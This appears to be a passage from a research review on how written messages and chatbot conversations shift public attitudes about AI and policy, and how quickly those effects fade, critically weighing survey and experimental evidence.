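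People's policy preferences can also change when the belief expected to drive them does not. Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all with ChatGPT accounts, three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They randomly assigned 504 to be encouraged to use ChatGPT and 537 to be told not to. Afterward, the encouraged group was more positive about AI than the other group, less likely to see it as a threat to humanity and less supportive of government limits on its use. They were no more afraid for their own jobs, yet they favored more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about others who would not. They did not register this explanation before the experiment, so it still needs a separate test. The survey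 took about 28 minutes and participants were not surveyed again, so it is not known whether any of these changes lasted.

### Saying that an argument is persuasive is not the same as being persuaded

One way to compare campaign messages is to ask people which they find most compelling. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, doing this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, conclude that campaigns should concentrate on harms close to everyday life.

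Their method, known as maximum difference scaling, ranks messages only against each other, so one theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages changed people's minds or none did. The survey did not compare people's attitudes before and after they read the messages, so the ranking may simply reflect what they already worried about. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, even if they had read no headlines. Each theme had only three messages, and a single one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, which is a problem for a campaign that hopes to mobilize them.

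A small test by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests that the arguments people find compelling may not be the ones that change their minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%.

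If those percentages describe all 500 people, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If each person who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which presented AI's contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. It was rated the third most compelling but ranked third from last at raising estimates. People may have rated how clearly it was written, or just been polite. Asking only which arguments were compelling would have made this one look effective.

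Counterarguments appeared to reverse the direction of change. In its first poll, AI Impacts printed objections below each argument. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, for example, the argument that AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare comes with the objection that it is unclear whether they will tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 people in the first poll, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later polls, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. People were not randomly assigned to the different polls, so other differences could have contributed. If the reversal is real, though, the effect of a one-sided message may disappear as soon as people hear the other side, even if they remember the message well.

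The answer format also affected people's estimates. People using a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. First estimates were lower when people chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. A study that used a slider right after a message and buttons at follow-up could therefore record a fall in concern among people who had not changed their minds.

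The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of experts' risk estimates, and a reader suggested in a comment on AI Impacts' page that this figure may have pulled down the estimates of people who had started higher. A similar text about experts' concerns appeared to do very well in a pilot study by Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, where 80% of those who read it said it had made them more concerned. But AI Impacts compared two answers from each person, while Wilson asked people whether they had changed.

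Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. Reading the text and answering the questions took an average of three minutes. Overall, 79% reported more concern and 81% more support for federal regulation. Wilson did not measure their views beforehand and had no control group. Participants could also choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". In the two Finnish mini-publics, people's own reports of change poorly matched the measured change. Wilson's participants may have reported more concern because they found the text worrying, even if they were no more worried than before.

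### An hour at Harvard

The clearest measured shift in beliefs about extinction came from a public lecture at Harvard on March 11, 2026. About 180 people attended the lecture, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

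Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

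| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had never heard of the subject. The four groups in the table began with similar estimates, so the differences between them arose during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but they caution against reading too much into this result because only two of the ten experts changed their estimates.

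The survey also measured one attitude, whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Total agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Total agreement had little room to rise because it started so high.

Zaller's account of opinion as an average of considerations would predict that newcomers to a subject move most. If someone holds three considerations about AI risk that average 40 on a 0-to-100 scale of concern, a message that adds a fourth at 80 raises the average to 50. For someone with 19 considerations and the same average, it raises the average only to 42. People who know the subject well may also have heard the argument already, in which case it adds nothing. But the next argument a newcomer hears, for or against, will move them almost as easily.

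However, people described their prior familiarity only after the event. Those whose views had just changed might have judged in hindsight that they had known little, which would exaggerate the pattern. Confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and tended to rise more among people whose estimates went up. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people really had updated their beliefs. But an audience that wanted to agree with an engaging speaker could give the same answers, as they acknowledge when discussing social pressure.

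The study had no control group, so the 6.4-point rise combines the effects of the talk, the discussion, the atmosphere in the room and answering the same question twice. The audience had chosen to attend and was unusually worried beforehand. Its average estimate was twice the 24% in AI Impacts' main poll, although the two questions differed. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. Soares had a stake in the result as both speaker and co-author, and the other author, Kestin, was the moderator. Nobody surveyed the audience again, and doing so now would be difficult because Kestin and Soares collected no identifying information.

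### What remained when researchers went back

In February 2023, researchers hired American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. ChatGPT was so new that only 15% of the participants knew it. The researchers first asked them whether they supported using predictive algorithms in place of human officials for decisions such as parole, police patrols, food stamps and visas. Three days later, they invited the workers to a second job, reading eight comments by experts and rating how positive each one was. Some workers read seven favorable comments about AI and one unfavorable, others read the reverse, and a third group read about fashion. The workers also had to pick the most persuasive comment and explain their choice.

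Four to seven days after this task, an apparently different employer invited the workers to an unrelated survey that repeated the questions about algorithms. Of the 2,375 people invited to the study, 1,502 completed it. The favorable comments still had a significant positive effect on support for using algorithms in government. Workers had also changed their minds when the comments contradicted their earlier views.

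This is stronger evidence of real change than an answer given immediately after the message. The workers had little reason to please an employer who, as far as they knew, had never shown them anything about AI. They had also worked through the comments and restated one in their own words, which readers of a news article seldom do. But a significant effect after several days doesn't show how much of the initial effect remained, and a delay of at most a week is short compared with the time a law stays in force.

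The experiment also varied whether an algorithm or a named member of staff assigned the workers to their task, and whether they got the better-paid job they wanted. Workers assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on algorithms in government did not change, either immediately or days later, even if the algorithm had denied them the job they wanted. The British adults who used ChatGPT for office tasks did change their views, but they were asked about the kind of AI they had just used. Few of the workers may have seen a connection between a hiring decision on a website and a government's use of algorithms in parole hearings.

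The longest follow-up comes from Germany, where Heß and Miano (2026) surveyed 4,506 full-time workers, invited by letter in November 2024, for *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*. Workers in the treated groups saw two occupations similar to their own but with higher typical wages. Some got a short introduction to the growing risk of losing work to automation and AI, then learned what share of the tasks in their own occupation and in each of the other two machines could do. Others learned about wages and vacancies, or about whether they would need retraining. The control group got no information.

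Workers in the control group gave themselves a 14% chance, on average, of looking for a job in one of the suggested occupations within a year. Information about automation raised this by 4.8 percentage points, and information about either wages or retraining raised it by 3.4. Combining messages added little. Automation plus wages raised it by 5.1 points, and automation plus retraining by 4.5. The effects came mainly from people with relevant misconceptions, such as those who had underestimated how much of their work machines could do.

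Heß and Miano surveyed the workers again nine months later and found that the effects on both beliefs and job-search intentions had persisted. Persistence alone does not show how much of the initial effects remained. The finding also does not show that attitudes toward AI last, because they asked workers what they would do about their own careers. The information was unusually personal. It also came with two specific jobs to consider, and those suggestions may explain some of the lasting effect. Among workers who received no information, beliefs about how easily machines could do another job were almost unrelated to willingness to look for that job.

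A trial that combined these strengths would give people information about AI, measure both their beliefs and their policy preferences, and survey them again months later. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial registered in June 2026, has the first two parts. Bottan and Preuss planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, which presented technology as a substitute for workers, presented it as a help to them, or covered an unrelated topic in economics. They would then ask about the labor market, redistribution and AI regulation. The registration lists no follow-up survey. With about 500 people per video, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an immediate difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. Detecting half that difference months later with the same probability would take about 2,000 people per video if the analysis did not adjust for earlier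 answers.

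## How fast do the effects of a message fade, and why?

About ten days after people read a political message, a little under half of its effect on their attitudes remains, on average. This figure comes from experiments on subjects such as the death penalty and free trade, because researchers who test messages about AI have almost always stopped measuring on the first day. It therefore applies to AI only by analogy. The experiments can still suggest why effects fade, because some messages kept nearly all of their effect while others lost it within days.

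### How much remains after days and weeks

Early experiments produced conflicting results. Coppock cites a 2004 study by Claes de Vreese on news about the enlargement of the European Union. People who saw coverage that treated enlargement as a contest of political strategy scored 0.44 points higher on a five-point cynicism scale than people who saw coverage of the issues at stake, but a week later the gap was only 0.02 points. In a study published in 2000, David Tewksbury and colleagues gave people news stories for or against regulating hog farms. The gap in support for regulation was 24.1 percentage points at first and 25.2 points three weeks later.

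Sophie Lecheler and de Vreese reported another lasting effect in 2011. Stressing the economic benefits of admitting Bulgaria and Romania to the EU raised support by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was 0.93 points after a day, 1.35 after a week and 0.81 after two weeks. Chance probably explains much of this variation, since real effects seldom shrink, grow and shrink again.

Coppock's 18 experiments included 60 comparisons between a message and a control, and participants answered the same questions again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained, with a standard error of 2 points, so the true average is probably between 40% and 48%. Large immediate effects lasted no better than small ones.

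Coppock expected the effects of new information to last and the effects of reminders of familiar things to fade as people's attention moved on. Coppock sorted the experiments by how long their effects should last on this theory, and registered ten of the 18 predictions in advance. On average, 58% of the initial effect remained where Coppock had predicted strong persistence, 34% where the prediction was moderate and 18% where it was weak. Individual experiments varied more than these averages, as these examples show.

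| Message | Predicted persistence | Retention after about 10 days | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings on capital punishment | Strong | 93% | 8 |
| Videos on the minimum wage | Strong | 62% | 6 |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | Strong | 52% | 3 |
| Arguments about free trade (Mechanical Turk) | Moderate | 49% | 8 |
| Arguments about free trade (national sample) | Moderate | 12% | 17 |
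| Gun control presented as a matter of safety or of rights | Moderate | −6% | 32 |
| Economists' consensus on five policies | Weak | 15% | 4 |

The two rows on free trade suggest that retention depends on the audience as well as the message. Coppock tested three sets of messages on both Mechanical Turk and a nationally representative sample. Averaged across the three sets, with more weight on the more precise estimates, retention was about 40% on Mechanical Turk and 22% in the national sample. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. All five experiments with a strong prediction used Mechanical Turk, so the 58% figure may overstate retention among the general public.

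The experiment on opinion pieces lasted longer than the others. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave each participant one of five published op-eds or none. The op-eds took libertarian positions on Amtrak, climate change, a flat income tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street, and people spent an average of two to four minutes reading one. Agreement with these positions rose by 0.43 to 0.92 points on seven-point scales. On broader scales that combined several questions about each issue, 52% of the effect remained after ten days and 50% after thirty. Of those who started, 84% answered at ten days and 69% at thirty, with no clear sign that the op-eds influenced who came back.

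Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with journalists, congressional staff, academics and other policy professionals, leaving out the op-ed on climate. According to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects several figures in the article, 3,571 people took part on Mechanical Turk and 2,181 in the professional sample. For the four op-eds used in both groups, the average immediate effect was 0.58 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk and 0.28 among the professionals. Among those who answered again ten days later, about half of the effect remained in each group, so the professionals had not reverted noticeably faster or slower.

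The thirty-day result shows that effects need not fade at a steady rate. If the op-eds had lost the same proportion of their effect in every ten-day period, 52% at day 10 would have become 0.52³, or 14%, by day 30. A curve with two parts fits much better. Suppose that half of the effect lasts and the other half shrinks by half every two days. Retention after t days is then

Retention = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(t/2)

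which gives 68% at day 3, 52% at day 10 and 50% at day 30. Only the last two figures have a measurement behind them, so the two-day half-life is a guess, and the part that appears to last may be fading too slowly to notice within a month.

Television advertising can lose its effect much faster. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, studied Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. They randomized when the advertisements began in 18 media markets and how often they ran, and polled about 1,000 registered voters a day. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, reports that the advertisements raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they aired and had an effect of −0.17 points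 the following week. With only 18 markets, the study could have missed a small remaining effect, but far less than half of the original effect survived.

The advertisement contained little for voters to learn. It showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry expressed pride in the state and mentioned its recent accomplishments. It also aimed to change a preference between candidates, not an attitude toward a policy, so the lack of information may not be the only reason its effect faded faster than that of the op-eds.

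Party cues, which tell people where politicians stand, contain little policy information either, but their effects don't vanish at once. The cues in Tappin and Hewitt's experiment moved opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and about half of that shift remained after three days. It is unclear whether any of it would have lasted longer. Coppock's experiment on endorsements by politicians estimated retention at −3% after ten days, but the standard error was 48 percentage points, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the effect lasted.

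### Forgetting

The simplest explanation for fading is that people stop thinking about the message. Something a person has just read comes to mind easily, but a few days later it competes with everything else the person knows. If survey answers depend on what comes to mind, as Zaller argued, effects should fall quickly at first, and fall most for messages that contain no new information. The results for the Texas advertisement fit both predictions. Coppock and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their op-ed results, the extra attention wore off within ten days and the information remained.

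Gerber and colleagues also considered the theory of on-line processing, which holds that people keep a running score of a candidate and adjust it whenever they learn something. The score should last even after they forget what they learned. Perry's gains disappeared too quickly for this theory to explain the advertisement's effect well.

The evidence that information lasts longer than reminders is weaker than the gap between 58% and 18% suggests. Much of it depends on how Coppock classified one experiment, which told people what economists agreed on about five policies. This was new information to many people, but Coppock predicted weak persistence because it more or less tells them the correct answer. Retention was 15%, and the estimate was so precise that it dominates the average for the weak group. Moving this experiment to the strong group would change the averages to roughly 46% for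 strong and 37% for weak, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Coppock registered the prediction before seeing the result, so hindsight did not affect the classification. But another researcher could reasonably have put the experiment in the strong group and concluded that the theory had failed.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured memory directly. They studied inoculation, which warns people about a misleading claim and explains what is wrong with it before they see it. In one experiment, people read such a warning about a petition that falsely suggests scientists disagree on whether humans are warming the climate. Separate groups then saw the petition immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. People who had read the warning rated scientific agreement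 higher than people who had not, by 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 at 8 days and 0.28 at 29 days. About 52% of the effect remained at 8 days and 38% at 29 days. This effect was on a belief about scientists, not an attitude toward climate policy.

Across five experiments with 11,759 participants, how much of the material people remembered was the best predictor of how long its effects lasted. But forgetting may not be why effects fade, because attentive people could both remember more and hold their views more firmly. The petition experiment provides a stricter test because it randomly assigned some people to read the warning a second time after 8 days. Three weeks later, they recalled its content much better than people who had read it once, by 0.74 standard deviations, but their ratings of scientific agreement were only 0.19 standard deviations higher, which was not statistically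 significant. If fading depended only on memory, such a large improvement in recall should have had a clearer effect on the ratings.

### Hearing the other side

A message can also lose its effect when people hear opposing ones. Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported in 2010 that when people receive competing messages at different times, they usually give the latest one the most weight because the effects of earlier ones have decayed. Forgetting and competition therefore reinforce each other, since a message that has partly faded does less to counter the next one.

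A 2022 study of climate change by Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood provides the clearest evidence on competition between messages. Porter writes in *Science Misinformation* that they randomly gave Americans different amounts of news about climate science, opinion articles that cast doubt on climate change, and news about the political debates over it. They surveyed participants in four waves, and 2,898 took part in the last. Science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, even among Republicans and people who had denied that humans cause climate change. Both gains faded in later waves.

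Opinion articles that cast doubt on climate science also reduced the gains from science coverage. These gains were "all but eliminated," according to *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, an announcement from the study's funder, the GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics. News about partisan conflict over climate did not have this effect, so people who changed their minds were apparently responding to the arguments against the science.

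Participants were randomly assigned to read the skeptical articles, so the study shows that competing messages can cancel an effect, but not that this is the only reason effects fade. People who saw no skeptical articles in the study also lost some of what they had gained, either because they forgot it or because they met skeptical claims elsewhere, and a survey cannot easily distinguish the two. The opposing message may also last. The climate op-ed that Coppock and colleagues tested defended skeptics. It initially shifted attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, and about half of that shift remained a month later.

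A lack of competing messages may explain why the effect of news about hog farms lasted for three weeks. People who read a story about hog farms are unlikely to see a rebuttal soon afterward, while an American who reads about climate science may see one the same day. However, the effects of climate messages do not always fade quickly. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports on climate advertisements aimed at people who do not read the news. In one set of comparisons, people in the treated group were about 3.5 times more likely than those in the control group to support investment in green energy, averaged over four surveys from 6 to 229 days after the campaign began.

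This is one of the longest follow-ups of any message, but the comparisons were quasi-experiments, which are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because the groups may have differed for reasons other than the advertisements. The surveys were also timed from the start of the campaign, not from when each person last saw an advertisement, so repeated exposure could have sustained the effect. Averaging over four surveys could also hide some decline. A second set of comparisons found a lasting improvement in beliefs about how fast the climate is changing. A third found no significant effect, probably because of a badly worded question.

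### Effort and facts

People who think hard about a message may form opinions that last longer. Chong and Druckman found that people who evaluated information carefully as it arrived had more stable attitudes and gave more weight to earlier messages. Careful thinking could also explain why 93% of the effect of the capital punishment findings remained, since people had to interpret graphs and an accompanying text. But people who habitually think carefully also differ from others in education and interest in politics, so careful thinking may not be the cause of their more stable attitudes.

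Other results fit this explanation less well. Theorists often describe party cues as shortcuts that save people the effort of thinking about a policy, so Tappin and Hewitt suggested that the cues' influence might fade faster than that of detailed information. But party cues kept about as much of their effect after three days as the op-eds did after ten. The comparison is loose because the cues had less time to fade, but their effect clearly lasted more than a few minutes.

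Maertens and colleagues also tested an online game in which players create and spread mock misinformation to learn how it works. Playing takes more effort than reading a warning, yet the game's effect fell from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.24 after nine days. About 31% of the effect remained, compared with 52% for the written warning after a similar interval. Active participation therefore did not guarantee a longer-lasting effect, although effort was not the only difference. The game taught six techniques instead of one fact, and its effect was measured by how reliable people found misleading posts.

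Another theory is that people remember the facts while their attitudes drift back toward where they started. Someone might remember that a policy would save money but oppose it again because party loyalty or an old dislike influences them as much as it did before. If so, follow-up surveys should find that gains in knowledge last better than changes in attitude. In the study by Nyhan, Porter and Wood, both declined, so this theory does not fully explain the fading they found.

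Correcting people's factual beliefs can leave their attitudes unchanged from the start, so there is no attitude change to fade. Porter describes experiments in ten countries in which corrections of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines made people's beliefs more accurate but changed neither their attitudes toward vaccination nor whether they got vaccinated. The experiments had an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect on either outcome.

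In some cases the attitudes last as well. Tappin and Hewitt cite experiments by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, who gave Americans detailed, interactive information about US income inequality. Some effects on attitudes to inequality and redistribution were about as large a month later. No single theory explains all of these results. Forgetting and competition have the best support, while the evidence for effort is mixed. Few experiments have tracked both facts and evaluations for long enough to test whether they fade at different rates.

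### What this implies for AI

Applying these findings to AI requires inference, and the closest comparison may be with other new technologies. In 2011, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen reported experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. Adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive, and once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in ways that favored it. If people respond similarly to AI, whoever reaches them first may have an advantage that later information does not easily remove, and facts alone are less likely to give a message a lasting effect.

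Most people know little about AI policy, which could help or hinder retention. A message is more likely to give them a new consideration, and new considerations seem to last, but they will also put up little resistance to the next message. In US elections, advertising has larger immediate effects in state and local races than in presidential ones, but those effects decay faster and more completely. Voters probably know less about local candidates, so the effects of messages about AI could follow the same pattern.

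AI is also constantly in the news, so people will often see the claims they have read both repeated and rebutted. An article warning of AI's dangers would probably be reinforced more than a hopeful one, since Americans already lean negative about AI. But retention would still be low if the same news made the control group just as worried. If people respond as they did to skeptical articles about climate change, an opinion article dismissing AI's dangers might weaken the warning's effect more than news that politicians disagree about AI.

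People can check only some claims about AI by using it. Someone who reads that chatbots make too many mistakes to be useful can soon test this on their own work, and may change their mind within days. Using a chatbot to write emails provides little evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction or how it will affect national employment. The effects of messages about those subjects should therefore depend more on memory and on what other people say. Personal use could still change those effects indirectly, by making people like or distrust AI as a whole.

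Party cues could become the strongest competing message, because politicians repeat them. If the parties take opposite sides on AI regulation, voters will keep hearing arguments for their own party's position, whether an article moved them toward it or away from it. The same article could then have a lasting effect on one party's voters and a brief effect on the other's, a difference researchers would miss if they reported only the average.

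Even the more favorable estimates imply small long-term effects on policy preferences. The 2024 article on AI's risks raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. If half of that remained after a month, as with the op-eds, the effect would be about 0.10 points. If 22% remained, as with Coppock's messages after ten days in the national sample, it would be about 0.05. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study that did not adjust for people's earlier answers would need about 3,500 people per group at follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, and about 14,000 to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

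## Do conversations produce longer-lasting change than messages?

A conversation usually changes people's minds more than a written message does, but the change does not seem to fade more slowly. In two studies of political attitudes, a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of talking to a chatbot remained about a month later. The newspaper op-eds that Coppock and colleagues tested kept about half their effect over a similar period. Conversations about prejudice and conspiracy theories have had much longer-lasting effects, which may be why dialogue has a reputation for lasting results.

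### Why a conversation might have a more lasting effect

A conversation can address a person's own objection. Suppose someone opposes licensing AI models because they think it would shut out small companies. An article about safety gives them a reason to support licensing but doesn't address their objection, so once they forget the article, they are likely to oppose licensing again. In a conversation, they could raise the objection and hear that the rule would apply only to the largest developers. If they accept this answer, they have less reason to return to their old view.

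Conversations may also make people think harder about the arguments. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo linked such thinking to longer-lasting attitudes in their elaboration likelihood model of 1986. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) argues that dialogue encourages this thinking because people have to put their thoughts into words and respond to counterarguments.

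A simpler explanation is that conversations contain more information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. Giving a model personal details, such as the person's initial attitude and the reasons for it, added only 0.4 points to its effect on a 100-point scale. Instructions that led models to make more factual claims increased the effect by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The 0.4 points may understate the effect of answering people's own reasons, since every model could already respond to whatever people typed. But if conversations work mainly because they contain more information, they should change attitudes more than short messages do, and those changes should fade at a similar rate.

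### Prejudice and conspiracy theories

In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published the best-known evidence for lasting effects. Canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes at each door talking with voters about transgender people and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Voters in the control group talked about recycling instead. Three months later, voters who had discussed transgender people were still less prejudiced than the control group.

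Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported a similar result for chatbots in 2024. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then argued against that evidence in a short written exchange, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. Few written messages have had effects that lasted nearly as well.

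### Political attitudes a month later

Results for policy attitudes are less impressive. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o with a 200-word message written by the same model. The message moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and the conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. Each participant had two conversations, the first on one of ten issues and the second on an issue from a much larger set. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% of the effect of the first conversation and 42% of the effect of the second remained.

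These percentages are close to what Coppock's messages retained on average after only ten days, so the conversations' effects may have lasted slightly better than those of most messages, though not better than those of the op-eds. The conversations' larger initial effect therefore matters more than how quickly it faded. After a month, 36% of a 9-point effect is 3.3 points. A message that started at 6.1 points and kept half of its effect, as the op-eds did, would leave 3.1.

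Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied attitudes that are harder to change, those toward candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot argued for Kamala Harris with some participants and for Donald Trump with others, in three rounds of written conversation. This moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The researchers surveyed the participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded.

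Lin and colleagues' main estimate is that about a third of the change remained. They compared each person's change at follow-up with their change right after the conversation. Among people with the same initial preference, those who had moved 10 points further right after the conversation were still 3.4 points further at follow-up. The estimate fell from 34% to 25% when the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original view.

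However, random variation in survey answers can look like lasting persuasion under this method. Suppose the conversation changed nobody's mind, and any two of a person's three answers correlated at 0.9. Among people who gave the same first answer, those who gave a higher second answer would tend to have had a higher opinion all along, so they would tend to give a higher third answer too. The method would then give a persistence estimate of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47%, even though there was no effect to persist. Lin and colleagues checked their method on simulated data, but the first two answers in their simulations contained no random error, so the problem could not appear.

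A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the original effect remained, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The follow-up was imprecise, as the results for voting intentions show. The pro-Harris chatbot had raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump chatbot, and 3.0 points remained. The pro-Trump chatbot had raised intentions to vote for Trump by 2.2 points, and none of that remained. The 95% intervals at follow-up were 0.4 to 5.5 points for Harris and −2.6 to 2.6 for Trump. They overlap so much that there may be no real difference between the two results.

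Conversations can also change how sure people are of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether a chatbot could strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs, an effect that lasted up to 21 days, but did not strengthen views on average. A follow-up survey that asked only whether people supported a policy could miss this kind of change. People who have become less sure may also be easier to persuade later, in either direction.

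### Four months after a conversation about kidneys

Sheen followed people for much longer. In the first of two experiments, 632 Americans rated their attitude toward letting people buy and sell kidneys, on a scale from 1 to 9. Most then had a four-minute exchange with a chatbot that argued for legalization. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own position. The table shows how much more attitudes changed in the conversation groups than in the control group.

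| Time of survey | People who answered | Effect (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 632 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 | No |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 | No |

Sheen concludes that attitude change persisted for eighteen weeks, based on comparing the conversation groups with their own starting point. Among those who answered the last survey, average support in these groups rose significantly, from 3.95 to 4.27, while the control group went from 3.61 to 3.57. However, the conversation groups did not differ significantly from the control group, which can happen even when only one of them changes significantly.

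The results also do not show that the effect disappeared. At eighteen weeks, the groups still differed by 0.36 points (0.32 + 0.04), roughly 60% of the immediate effect. The decline looks steeper in the table because each effect is divided by the spread of people's changes, which grew over the four months as individuals drifted in both directions. With only 85 people left in the control group, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.85, so the effect could have faded completely or persisted in full.

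The second experiment used a newer model and added free trade as a topic. Among 867 people, the immediate effect was 0.36 standard deviations. A week later it was 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. About a third of the effect remained, compared with about 60% after a week in the first experiment. Chance could explain much of this difference, but an effect that can shrink by two-thirds in a week does not clearly last longer than the effect of a message.

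These experiments do not test Sheen's theory that active thinking makes the effects of conversations last, because no group read the same arguments without replying. In the second experiment, people who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more after a week, with a correlation of 0.12. How accurately people could recall an argument from the conversation was unrelated to how much they had changed. As in the inoculation experiments, the correlation does not show that memory made the change last.

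### A small study in which the effect seemed to grow

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that the effect of a conversation grew stronger over two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong, whose average age was 23, to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, using a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts again.

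When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at follow-up, though the further decline was not statistically significant. Ratings of the acts in the control conversations also drifted down, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that drift gives an effect of 0.47 points both times, so retention was about 100%.

When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the effect rose slightly, from 1.25 to 1.52 points net of the control conversations. But only 26 people had given any ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue in this direction, and this change was also not significant.

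Full retention after two weeks would still be better than most messages achieve. But the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low answers tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. The control conversations covered both high and low ratings, so the upward and downward shifts would largely cancel out there. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, the sample is too small to outweigh the studies of political attitudes. The effect also didn't extend reliably to the closely related question of how severely the person should be punished. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on those answers at first, but that effect was gone two weeks later.

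### One open conversation and eight weeks of covert argument

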